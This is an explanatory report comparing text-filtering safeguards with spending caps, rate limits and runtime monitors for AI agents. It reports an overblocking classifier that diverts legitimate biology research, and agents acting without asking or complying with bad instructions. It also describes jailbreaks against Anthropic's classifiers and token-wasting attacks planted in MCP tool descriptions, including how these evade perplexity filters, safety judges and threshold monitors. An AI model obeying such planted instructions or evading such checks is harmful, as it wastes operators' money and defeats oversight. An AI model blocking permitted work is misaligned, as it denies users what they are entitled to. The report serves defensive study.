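# Filtering text or limiting effects: safeguards for AI harms that no single message reveals

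## What content-based and consequence-based safeguards look at

Many safeguards for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, check text. For example, a filter checks for a request for help building a weapon, or for an answer that explains how. This works when the message reveals the harm, but some harms don't show in any single message. Software that pays bills can overspend through payments that each look normal. Data can leak from a company a few characters at a time, a competitor can copy a model by sending ordinary questions from thousands of accounts, and months of friendly conversation can leave a person worse off. Engineers address these harms with safeguards that count or limit what a system does, such as spending caps and programs that monitor the system as it runs and can halt it.

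Research has so far concentrated on the text. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with what a model takes in, such as malicious instructions, and only 4.7% with the misuse of its tools. In *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, OpenAI argues that filtering inputs is not enough to defend against instructions that attackers plant in web pages and emails, and that the design must also limit the damage when some attacks succeed.

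### An assistant that pays invoices

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, using the results to decide what to do next. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a cycle of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the stored state, which repeats until the goal is met, the budget runs out or the model refuses. Common tools include web browsing, databases, mail and payments.

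Take a small firm whose office manager types "Pay this week's supplier invoices." The agent searches the mailbox, opens an invoice for €40 from a paper supplier, finds the supplier in the accounts and calls the payment tool with an amount, an account number and a reference. The bank returns a confirmation. The agent marks the invoice as paid, goes on to the next one, and at the end tells the manager that everything is settled. The full record of such a run (model outputs, tool calls and tool results, in order) is its trajectory. A safeguard can sit at any point the run passes through:

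| Point | What passes there | What a safeguard there can check | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The manager's request | Its wording | Content |
| Tool call | "Pay €40 to Harlow Paper, reference 1182" | The command, before it runs | Content |
| Tool result | The invoice, the bank's confirmation | Text coming back to the model | Content |
| Response | "All invoices are paid" | Its wording | Content |
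| Network | Connections to the bank and elsewhere | Destinations, bytes sent | Consequence |
| Bill | Money paid out, and the model provider's own charges | Running totals | Consequence |
| Account history | Everything the firm has asked for this month | Counts over many runs | Consequence |
| Outside world | Bank balance, supplier records, the manager | What actually changed | Consequence |

Commercial products fall mostly in the upper half of the table. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four places to intervene, which match the first four rows, and a classifier checks for harmful content at each. An input filter is a classifier that screens the prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter screens the response before the user or a tool receives it.

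A safeguard can check only what passes through its position. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can become an action. It compares eight arrangements of checks, ranging from none to enforcement in the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and the network. A simple gateway between the agent and its tools reads the whole payment request but covers only one of the 15 routes. The kernel position covers 13 with certainty, but from there the payment is just a connection to some address, with nothing to show which tool or session made it. The test runs exercised only four routes, so most of this comparison rests on analysis. They also suggest that 13 is an upper limit, because the kernel product tested left eight of 15 actions unchecked, including every tool call.

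### What each kind takes as input

A content-based safeguard allows or blocks something based only on the text of a prompt, response or transcript. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for checks that search an agent's inputs for malicious patterns or harmful content. This report uses the wider sense because checks on responses and whole transcripts are also limited to the text.

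A consequence-based safeguard bases its decisions on measured effects or counted quantities, such as money, tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), bytes sent, records changed or outcomes for users. A rate limit caps how much of a quantity one identity may use per unit of time. A budget sets a total that nobody may exceed, and the program that tracks it enforces it by refusing the next action. Both depend on the identity to which the count is attached, which may be an account, an API key (the password by which one program uses another), a payment method or an organisation. An egress control limits where a system may send data, or how much, usually to prevent exfiltration, the movement of data to someone who should not have it. A runtime monitor is a program that watches events during a run and can stop the run.

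Some safeguards look as if they straddle the line. A trajectory judge is a model that reads a whole trajectory and gives a verdict. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) is a working one: it gathers tool use, thoughts, actions and observations into one record and rules just before the agent delivers its final reply, since a check after every tool call would slow the run. It has a much longer view than a filter, but what it reads is still text, so it counts as content-based. (In the invoice example the money has also left by the time it rules.)

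Rules on tool calls come closer to the action, but they check the command, not its result. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) has 170 such rules, which allow a command, warn about it, block it or send it for review before it runs. They gave the right verdict in 95% of 300 test scenarios. *MobileGrail* (2026), a guard for agents that operate phones, also judges each action before its outcome exists. So "refuse any payment above €500" is a content-based rule, even though it is about money, because the payment amount appears in the command. "Refuse once this week's payments reach €2,000" is consequence-based, because the weekly total isn't in any one command.

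Judges that gather their own evidence are the hardest to classify. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that score only the material they are given from judges that open files, query databases or rerun code. A judge that queries the bank's ledger bases its verdict on a measured effect, so it belongs with the consequence-based safeguards even though a language model does the reading. The line between this judge and one that reads only the agent's trajectory is thin, since the trajectory also contains results from the bank. But it contains only the results the agent happened to look up.

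### The same-text argument

Suppose a checker receives exactly the same text from two runs, and only one of them does harm. The checker must either block both or allow both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) give the proof for factory machines in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*. An operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The command should be allowed when the light curtain, a safety beam in front of the machine, is clear, and blocked when something interrupts the beam. Write c for the command, s for the state of the machine and σ(c, s) for the correct verdict. If there are two states with σ(c, s₁) ≠ σ(c, s₂), then any function f(c) of the command alone returns the same verdict for both and is wrong in one of them. Random answers do not help. A checker that is right for s₁ with probability q is right for s₂ with probability 1 −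 q, so its expected number of correct verdicts across the two states is q + (1 − q) = 1, whatever q is.

An agent that sends the instruction "Pay €40 to Harlow Paper, reference 1182" once settles a bill. If it sends the same instruction ten thousand times, perhaps because the bank's confirmation keeps getting lost and the agent keeps retrying, the firm loses €400,000 and is ruined. A filter on the tool call receives identical text each time, so it must either block the payment, which stops the firm from buying paper, or allow all ten thousand. A weekly budget of €2,000 checks only the total spent, so it allows fifty payments and blocks the fifty-first.

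A judge that reads a whole trajectory may catch repeated payments that a filter reading one message at a time would miss, because it would find the same payment thousands of times in one record. If the payments come from ten thousand separate runs, though, each trajectory contains only one of them, and the judge can't see the repetition either. Whether two cases contain "the same text" therefore depends on which text the checker reads.

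Another reply is that real situations seldom look exactly alike. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the result for situations that look nearly alike. It measures the difference between two situations by total variation distance, the most that the probability of any set of transcripts differs between them. If that distance is 0.05, an agent's probability of going ahead differs by at most five percentage points between the two situations, whatever checks surround it. Checks that let the harmful payment through at most 1% of the time would therefore let the harmless one through at most 6% of the time. The paper also shows that when two situations are indistinguishable, an extra check that reads the same transcript lowers the probability of action equally in both, so telling them apart requires information that was not available before.

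*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) examines gates that approve an agent's changes to a database. It finds that if a gate receives identical inputs in a valid and an invalid case, it can avoid approving the invalid change only by withholding approval from the valid one too.

This also applies beyond text. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) explains that no monitor can report a fault if the faulty run and a sound run produce the same observations forever. A spending cap, for example, counts the same €1,900 whether the money went to suppliers or to a thief. Consequence-based safeguards avoid the limits of text because they use a different input, but that input has its own limits. For instance, a count of completed harms leaves out attempts that another barrier stopped. In one condition reported in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama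 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82%, while only 41% took effect.

### Where a harm can be if it is not in the text

The harm can come from many actions added together, as with the repeated payment. Dehghantanha lists the deliberate version, in which an attacker makes an agent run up bills, as "Denial of Cash". Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, harms the copied model's owner in the same way, because many answers together may give away a good part of the model even though each one reveals almost nothing.

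Harm can come from a combination of events. He and Yu describe a purchase order that remains valid after either of two changes but not after both. Suppose the order is for 60 units, 20 units are already committed, and the cap is 100. If commitments rise to 40 (He and Yu use 45, which would exceed the cap by itself), the order still fits, at exactly 100. If the cap instead falls to 80, the order also fits. After both changes, the firm would hold 100 units against a cap of 80, though a check on each change separately would pass both.

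Sometimes the whole combination appears in one session. Yang's system monitors for sequences such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it out, where each step is innocent alone. Decomposition means splitting a forbidden project into requests that are each permissible. If someone spreads those requests over several sessions or accounts, no single text contains the whole project.

The harm can also be a change in a person or a system that nobody writes down. After six months without a mistake, the office manager may stop looking at the payments, which makes the firm much easier to rob, but no transcript records that change. For computer systems, *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measured what transcripts miss. The study gave the same judge model either an agent's trajectory or read-only access to the environment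 the agent had left behind. Of 127 real harms, both versions caught 66, only the version that inspected the environment caught another 33, only the trajectory judge caught another 10, and both missed 18. In one case the agent had replaced a user's stored payment card with a decoy, but the trajectory recorded only that it had written a card.

Ten of the harms showed up only in the trajectory. In eight of these, the harm was that the agent complied with a bad instruction, without changing the environment. Inspection also raised more false alarms where the test set allowed them to be counted, with 14 on 86 harmless runs against 6 for the trajectory judge.

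### "Cannot" and "does badly"

The text probably contained some evidence of the 33 harms that the trajectory judge missed, but the judge treated it as acceptable. The judge missed 31 harms across two of the three test environments, and in 27 of these its stated reasons cited authorisation, instructions or routine. The misses therefore do not prove that text could not have revealed the harms.

A safeguard cannot, in principle, prevent a harm when a harmful and a harmless case give it the same input. It fails in practice when the input contains the difference between the cases but the safeguard still errs. A better model or better instructions might fix the second kind of failure but not the first. One can tell the two apart by supplying the missing information and checking whether the safeguard still errs.

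Taukoor and colleagues tested four models on 15 pairs of cases, each pair the same command in two machine states that call for opposite answers. Given the text alone, one model allowed everything and another refused everything, so neither got a pair right. The other two got one pair each, through random variation between repeated answers. Given the rules and the machine's state as well, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. The text is identical within each pair, so no model could reliably get pairs right from it alone. The model that scored 0 with the added information had everything it needed but still refused nearly every command. Fifteen pairs are too few to rate any model, but enough to show both kinds of failure.

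Even newer models fail when the text they see doesn't reveal the problem. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight reservation under a name that matched two reservations. Three of the newest Claude and GPT models never cancelled without asking when the search tool listed both reservations, but they did so in 93 to 100% of runs when it returned only one and gave no hint of another.

The two failures are easy to confuse, because a checker that cannot see the faults can still score respectably. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a scripted customer-service agent that pays refunds, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge model that received only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged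 the matching faultless runs just as often, with identical verdicts in all 151 pairs, so it had detected nothing. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. Yet when the fault was a false promise added to the reply, where it was plainly visible, the model reliably caught one of four such sentences and almost never caught the other three.

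Both failures also occur in consequence-based safeguards. In the tests by Toyoda and colleagues, a direct network connection bypassed the gateway, so better gateway rules could not have caught it. The kernel product missed one type of network message because its developers had not yet written the check for it.

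## Weapons instructions: a harm that a text filter can stop

Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous to hand over even once because the text itself is harmful, whereas a €40 payment may be harmless or ruinous depending on how many came before it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built and tested text filters to block such instructions, and the results give a fair idea of what a filter can do under favorable conditions.

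### Why measuring effects fails here

A consequence-based safeguard needs something to measure while there is still time to act. With weapons instructions, the provider sees only the question and the answer. Anyone who uses the answer does so in a laboratory, perhaps months later, and nobody tells the provider. Quantities the provider can count, such as tokens, don't help much either, because a dangerous answer may be no longer than a chemistry lesson.

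A budget also assumes that some loss is tolerable. A firm that caps its payments at €2,000 a week accepts that it may lose €2,000. That assumption makes no sense for a pathogen that spreads from person to person, because a single release may be enough to start a pandemic. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Measurement might also fail, even after the event. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak.

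The attacker also gets little feedback, which helps the filter. A novice can't tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one without trying it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), Anthropic's first paper on these filters, argues that a novice would therefore need reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question along the way. So the paper focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field.

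Their illustrative model gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But someone who already knows nine of the steps still has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about the last one. thezvi raises this problem with Anthropic's risk assessment, arguing that an attacker may be stuck at only one point and that a single conversation could get them past it.

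### How Anthropic builds the filter

The engineers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted substances. Sharma and colleagues found that the list of permitted topics was essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

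The engineers then turn the rules into training examples. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and a second model removes any accidental refusals. The engineers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks, and add a pool of ordinary questions and answers so that the classifier learns to let ordinary text through.

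The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned on these examples. It receives the whole prompt inside a template that describes the task, and its next-token prediction is the verdict.

The output classifier's task is harder because a chatbot displays its answer while still producing it. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and the system cuts the response off if that probability passes a threshold. Each training example has a single label y, which is 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 if not. For every T′, training penalises the gap between y and the estimate p(y = 1 | first T′ tokens). Later text cannot reverse a cutoff, so training gradually shifts from comparing y with the estimate at each token to comparing it with the highest estimate so far.

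Someone still has to choose the thresholds. A lower threshold stops more attacks, but it also stops more harmless requests, such as homework questions. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on these false positives. One limit was that the false-positive rate on a collection of everyday conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point.

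### The 2025 tests

Anthropic tested two versions, and their results are easy to confuse. It paid outsiders to attack the first, a prototype, in an exercise known as red-teaming. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to, until the team found that the system had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the response. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it.

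The second version was practical, but the evidence that it worked came from automated tests, in which jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the filter. On 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

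People eventually broke the filter in a public trial in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that 339 people got past it on at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons, in about 3,700 hours of attempts between them. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier for attackers than real life would be, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filter unchanged throughout.

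### What the successor changed

Further testing found attacks that exploited the gap between the two classifiers, one of which saw only the request and the other only the answer. A reply such as "the second one, for about an hour" is meaningless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the response as the model writes it, in light of the preceding conversation.

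This worked better but used 50% more computing. To reduce this, the team added a lighter check that runs first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The first check can flag more harmless exchanges, since a false alarm there uses some extra computing but the user never notices.

The first check in the final version is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes while producing text. According to the paper's calculation for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier. The probe still counts as content-based because the model computes its activations from the conversation, so identical conversations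 produce identical activations.

Two responses can share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening towards 50%. The new method gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty. The method also averages scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't cause a text to be flagged.

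Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Filter's computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
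| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is the best supported of these results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final filter costs roughly 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, which is correct relative to the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third relative to the old design's 0.073% rate in the newer comparison, where both intermediate versions also refused less than the final one.

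The gain in robustness is less certain than it looks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the old design's rate, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in the same number of attempts, but would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the two-stage version's rate, they would have found one or none about half the time. These figures treat attempts as independent, and the systems also protected different models. Experts from outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. thezvi notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, seems much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what is possible.

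Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, where it normally scored 74.2%. It scored 32.3% under one attack method and 49% under another. The difference worried the team because it suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

### Ten harmful requests in a million

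Suppose a provider receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and its filter catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to this rate for testing. The filter would wrongly flag about 1,000 requests, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct is πt / (πt + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate. Since t is already 100% in the example, the filter can improve the result only by lowering f. Halving f to 0.05% raises the share of correct flags to only 2%. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall to 0.001%, or one mistake in 100,000 harmless requests.

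Whether 1% is good enough depends on what the provider does with a flag. If the provider only withholds an answer, it disappoints a hundred harmless users for each harmful request it stops. That is justified if stopping the harmful request matters more than answering the hundred harmless ones, which is easy to believe for weapons that could kill thousands, even if few such requests would ever have led to a weapon. It would not be justified for a filter against swearing. A flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 is close to useless as grounds for closing an account without further review.

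Counting flags per account helps to some extent, and Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. But false positives don't fall at random. Sharma and colleagues found a larger rise in them on chemistry questions, so a toxicology student may set off the filter every evening, whereas random mistakes would rarely flag the same harmless user several times.

A mistake at Anthropic provided a rough base rate for misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months the classifiers did not run on conversations from about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later had a model check all of the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found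 no clearly concerning misuse. A filter with the 2026 system's 0.05% refusal rate would have blocked about 66,500 exchanges, perhaps without stopping any attackers. However, a low rate of attempts among paid contractors is weak evidence about the general public.

In the same episode, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no jailbreak was necessary. thezvi argues that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had bypassed them entirely. Tests that count jailbreaks per thousand attempts don't measure the risk of such a bypass.

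### One passage, two readers

The text of a request often doesn't determine whether the request is harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The same explanation of either could help a student, a drug company or an attacker, and a filter that checks only the text must treat all three alike.

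When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests. A flagged request goes to Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task and that the overblocking became a running joke. The founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

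In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through. The classifier still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, along with some very likely harmless requests as a safety margin. Anthropic accepts that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

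Five cases in Anthropic's misuse report show how the filters affect working scientists, whom the company does not accuse of intending harm. In one, the classifier blocked help with a grant application for work on making chikungunya more transmissible. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developers then arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. In another, a researcher planned bird flu experiments over several weeks and thousands of messages. Filters on stronger models confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judges gave mostly clerical help.

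The classifier largely did not block the other three. Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for one user in about an hour, on how pox viruses evade the immune system. The research was meant to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. The other two users researched venoms and toxins, which the classifier allowed because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm."

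That claim is too sweeping for the whole subject. Few students need a production method for a known nerve agent, so a filter can prevent a good deal of harm there with little loss to legitimate users. The claim holds better for research on new molecules, where Anthropic wants to give the safeguard information about who is asking, which the text lacks. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers verified professionals more permissive filters, so the same question can be answered for one account and refused for another. That decision depends on how well the provider can establish identity, and several users in the five cases had come through resellers or signed up with randomly generated email addresses.

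## A tool server that multiplies an agent's costs

A filter can block weapons instructions because the text itself is dangerous, but a weather report is harmless text even if the agent that fetched it used hundreds of times as many tokens as needed. Whoever pays for the model bears the extra cost, and nothing in the question or answer shows it. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that deliberately causes this waste and tests whether the usual safeguards would catch it.

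### How the attack works

Agents get many of their tools from third parties, which run tool servers. A tool server is a program that lists its tools, receives the agent's calls and returns results, often using a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In this attack, the attacker controls one server that the user has already connected. The attacker can't change the model, the user's question or the agent's instructions, and can't act until the agent calls the server's tool for an ordinary reason.

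Even on the server, the attacker changes only the wording of the descriptions of what a call should contain and of the notices the server returns. The tool keeps its name and function, but the new wording presents a simple lookup as a procedure with several stages. The agent has to make a new call for each stage and write a long, useless passage into every call. After the last stage, the server returns the genuine result, and the agent passes it on to the user.

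The team refined the wording with an automated search. A language model made one small edit at a time, and the search used short test runs to check whether agents still went through all the stages and wrote at length, then continued from the most promising versions. With Qwen-3-32B on one set of questions, this raised the handwritten attack's success rate from 51% to 80.5% and its token use from 37,425 to 65,273 per question.

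### From long answers to long runs

Attacks that waste a model's computation are older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues described "sponge examples", inputs that make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. Later attacks used prompts that make language models write very long answers, which a user would probably notice. OverThink, published by Kumar and colleagues in 2025, is less noticeable. It plants a hard decoy problem in a document the model retrieves. The model works on the decoy in its hidden reasoning, then answers the real question correctly.

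These attacks all act within a single answer, which operators limit to some number of tokens, M, so an attack can waste at most M tokens. But an agent writes something new after every tool result, so a run of n turns can use up to n × M tokens. In the experiment, M was 16,384 and the standard attack used six calls, which allows 98,304 tokens. Attacked runs averaged between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens, or 58% to 92% of that maximum. OverThink, which the team adapted for comparison, never averaged more than 13,053. Spreading it over six calls raised the highest average only to 15,426, so extra turns add few tokens unless the agent also writes at length in each one.

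The n × M bound covers only what the model writes. Before each call the model also rereads the whole conversation, and providers charge for that too. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) show that if the first prompt has P tokens and every tool result adds T, then N model calls read N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2 tokens in total. With P = 1,000 and T = 10,000, six calls read 156,000 tokens and twelve read 672,000. Doubling the number of calls in this example more than quadruples the tokens read, and limiting the length of each answer does not prevent that.

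### What the attack cost

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 261 questions from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two public benchmarks for models that use tools. Each question needed one tool. The agent ran in a simulator on the team's own hardware, and the tools returned fixed placeholder results. The table gives average output tokens per question for five of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The last column shows how much an attacker could still inflate a run if the operator capped it at 5,000 tokens.

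| Model and benchmark | Normal | Under attack | Multiple | Multiple possible under a 5,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 19 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, ToolBench | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 8 |
| Seed-32B, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 5 |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 4 |

The headline multiple of 658 comes from the combination with the lowest total under attack. The multiple is so high because Mistral Large normally needs only 87 tokens per question. Across all twelve combinations, token use varies by a factor of 15 in normal operation but only 1.6 under attack. The absolute figure, roughly 60,000 to 90,000 tokens per question, is therefore more useful than the multiple to whoever pays the bill.

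Most users would still have received the right answer. Llama-3.3-70B completed 98.1% of the ToolBench tasks without the attack, and under attack 96.2% of its runs both went through the long procedure and ended correctly. The gap was wider for some other models, and widest for a DeepSeek version of Llama on BFCL, at 95.4% against 76.3%. Some of that model's other runs under attack may have reached the right answer without the long procedure.

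Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, it went from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. The attack also raised peak use of the memory where the graphics processors keep the text they are working on, from less than 1% to between 35% and 74%. Other users' requests need the same memory, so the attack would also slow down customers who had never connected the malicious tool. An ordinary workload on the same machine produced about half as many tokens per second during the attack, with losses of 35% to 66% depending on the model and benchmark.

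### What the text-based defences caught

The first defence was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 13 means that the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. Such filters are good at catching gibberish attacks. The team set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine tool description, which was 59, 39 or 94 depending on the scoring model. Attacked runs scored 13, 11 and 15, well below these thresholds. The attack is written in plain sentences, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag genuine tools.

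The team next tested self-monitoring, an added instruction that asks the model to consider whether its own behaviour looks suspicious and to stop if so. They also gave whole trajectories to two safety judges, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, to label as safe or unsafe. All three methods often flagged the OverThink attacks, in which the decoy is unrelated to the user's question. But each flagged fewer than 3% of the runs under the new attack, in which the useless writing looks like part of using the tool.

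A judge could in principle detect the waste from the text, since the trajectory runs to 80,000 tokens for a question that normally takes 260. The two judges missed it because they look for dangerous or offensive content. There was none, so "safe" was a fair answer to the question they got. Zhou and colleagues did not test a judge instructed to look for waste, which might do much better. But it would have to read all 80,000 tokens, which would add to the bill, and if it ruled only at the end of the run, the money would already be spent.

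A later attack leaves less for text-based checks to detect. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a software company that sells access to an agent for a flat fee, so the company pays for any extra work. The attacker is a customer who supplies a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job has finished and asks the agent to confirm this before stopping. If other activity keeps the job from finishing, the agent keeps checking. Qwen3.8-27B made 5 calls when the system was quiet and 40, the most it could make, when updates kept arriving. The tool and the request were the same both times, so a scanner that inspects them before the run gets identical text in both cases, as in the same-text argument.

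The attack has little effect without both the tool and the request. The agent made 4 calls with only the tool and 7 with only the request. Five scanners for malicious tools flagged none of the 22 that Yu and colleagues gave them, and four research detectors flagged between zero and six. Newer models are also vulnerable. On one group of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 made about 2,700 calls instead of the normal 29, a 94-fold increase. On the other groups where the team counted calls, the increase was between 1.7-fold and 18-fold. Every attacked run passed the task's original checks. The team chose the tasks and simulated the background updates, so these figures show what can happen rather than what usually would.

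### What a cap leaves open

The remaining defences in the original experiment capped either total tokens per session or the number of tool calls. A cap limits the loss regardless of what the text contains, but it doesn't reveal that an attack is happening. The attack still succeeded against most models under tight caps, because the attacker can shorten the procedure to fit and use up most of the allowance.

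A single cap works poorly because normal token use varies widely, as the table shows. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, an attacker could make Mistral Large use 57 times its normal amount on BFCL, but could make Seed-32B use only about 4 times its normal amount on ToolBench. Lowering the cap to 1,298 would still let an attacker make Mistral Large use 15 times its normal amount. It would also cut off many legitimate runs of Seed-32B, because 1,298 is that model's average and many questions must take more.

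The cap is still well worth having, since it would reduce the Mistral Large loss by 91%, from 57,255 tokens to 5,000. But smaller losses can add up across sessions. If a company handles 10,000 such questions a day at $10 per million tokens, normal use costs $8.70 a day, while runs that all stop just short of the cap cost $500. No single session exceeds its limit, so the company could detect the problem only by totaling use across sessions.

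Caps can also stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 long tasks with a fixed limit of $0.10 each, and it completed 13. It completed 22 when the program running the agent released more money after verifying progress, which suggests that the cap's design matters (see the case of the runaway accounting agent). Few developers seem to have considered the problem. The same team scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP server and connection code and found signs of any such safeguard in only 71, though the scan may have missed some because these limits belong mainly on the agent's side of the connection.

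### Comparing a run with normal use

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing each run with a baseline of normal behaviour, but they did not build or test this. In principle it solves the problem of the single cap. A limit of four times the normal average would be 348 tokens for Mistral Large on BFCL and 5,192 for Seed-32B on ToolBench, so an attacker could get at most a fourfold increase from either. But the average doesn't show how much normal runs vary. If honest questions sometimes take ten times the average, a fourfold limit will stop them.

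Two later projects tested versions of the idea. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that raises an alarm if the prompt grows between calls by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than three times the length of the first prompt (with an exemption for small steps). It gave 2 false alarms in 1,050 normal runs. An attacker who knows the thresholds can stay below them, as the team showed by constructing a run that grew by 9,999 tokens at each step. A fixed limit on prompt length caught that run at the third call, after it had cost about ten cents. The team tested seven runs in total, six of them built to evade the monitor, and the full set of checks kept the cost of each to $0.105 or less. These tests were calculations on constructed data, not live attacks, but they suggest that it makes sense to use the monitor to catch careless attackers early and fixed limits to cap the costs that careful ones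 can cause.

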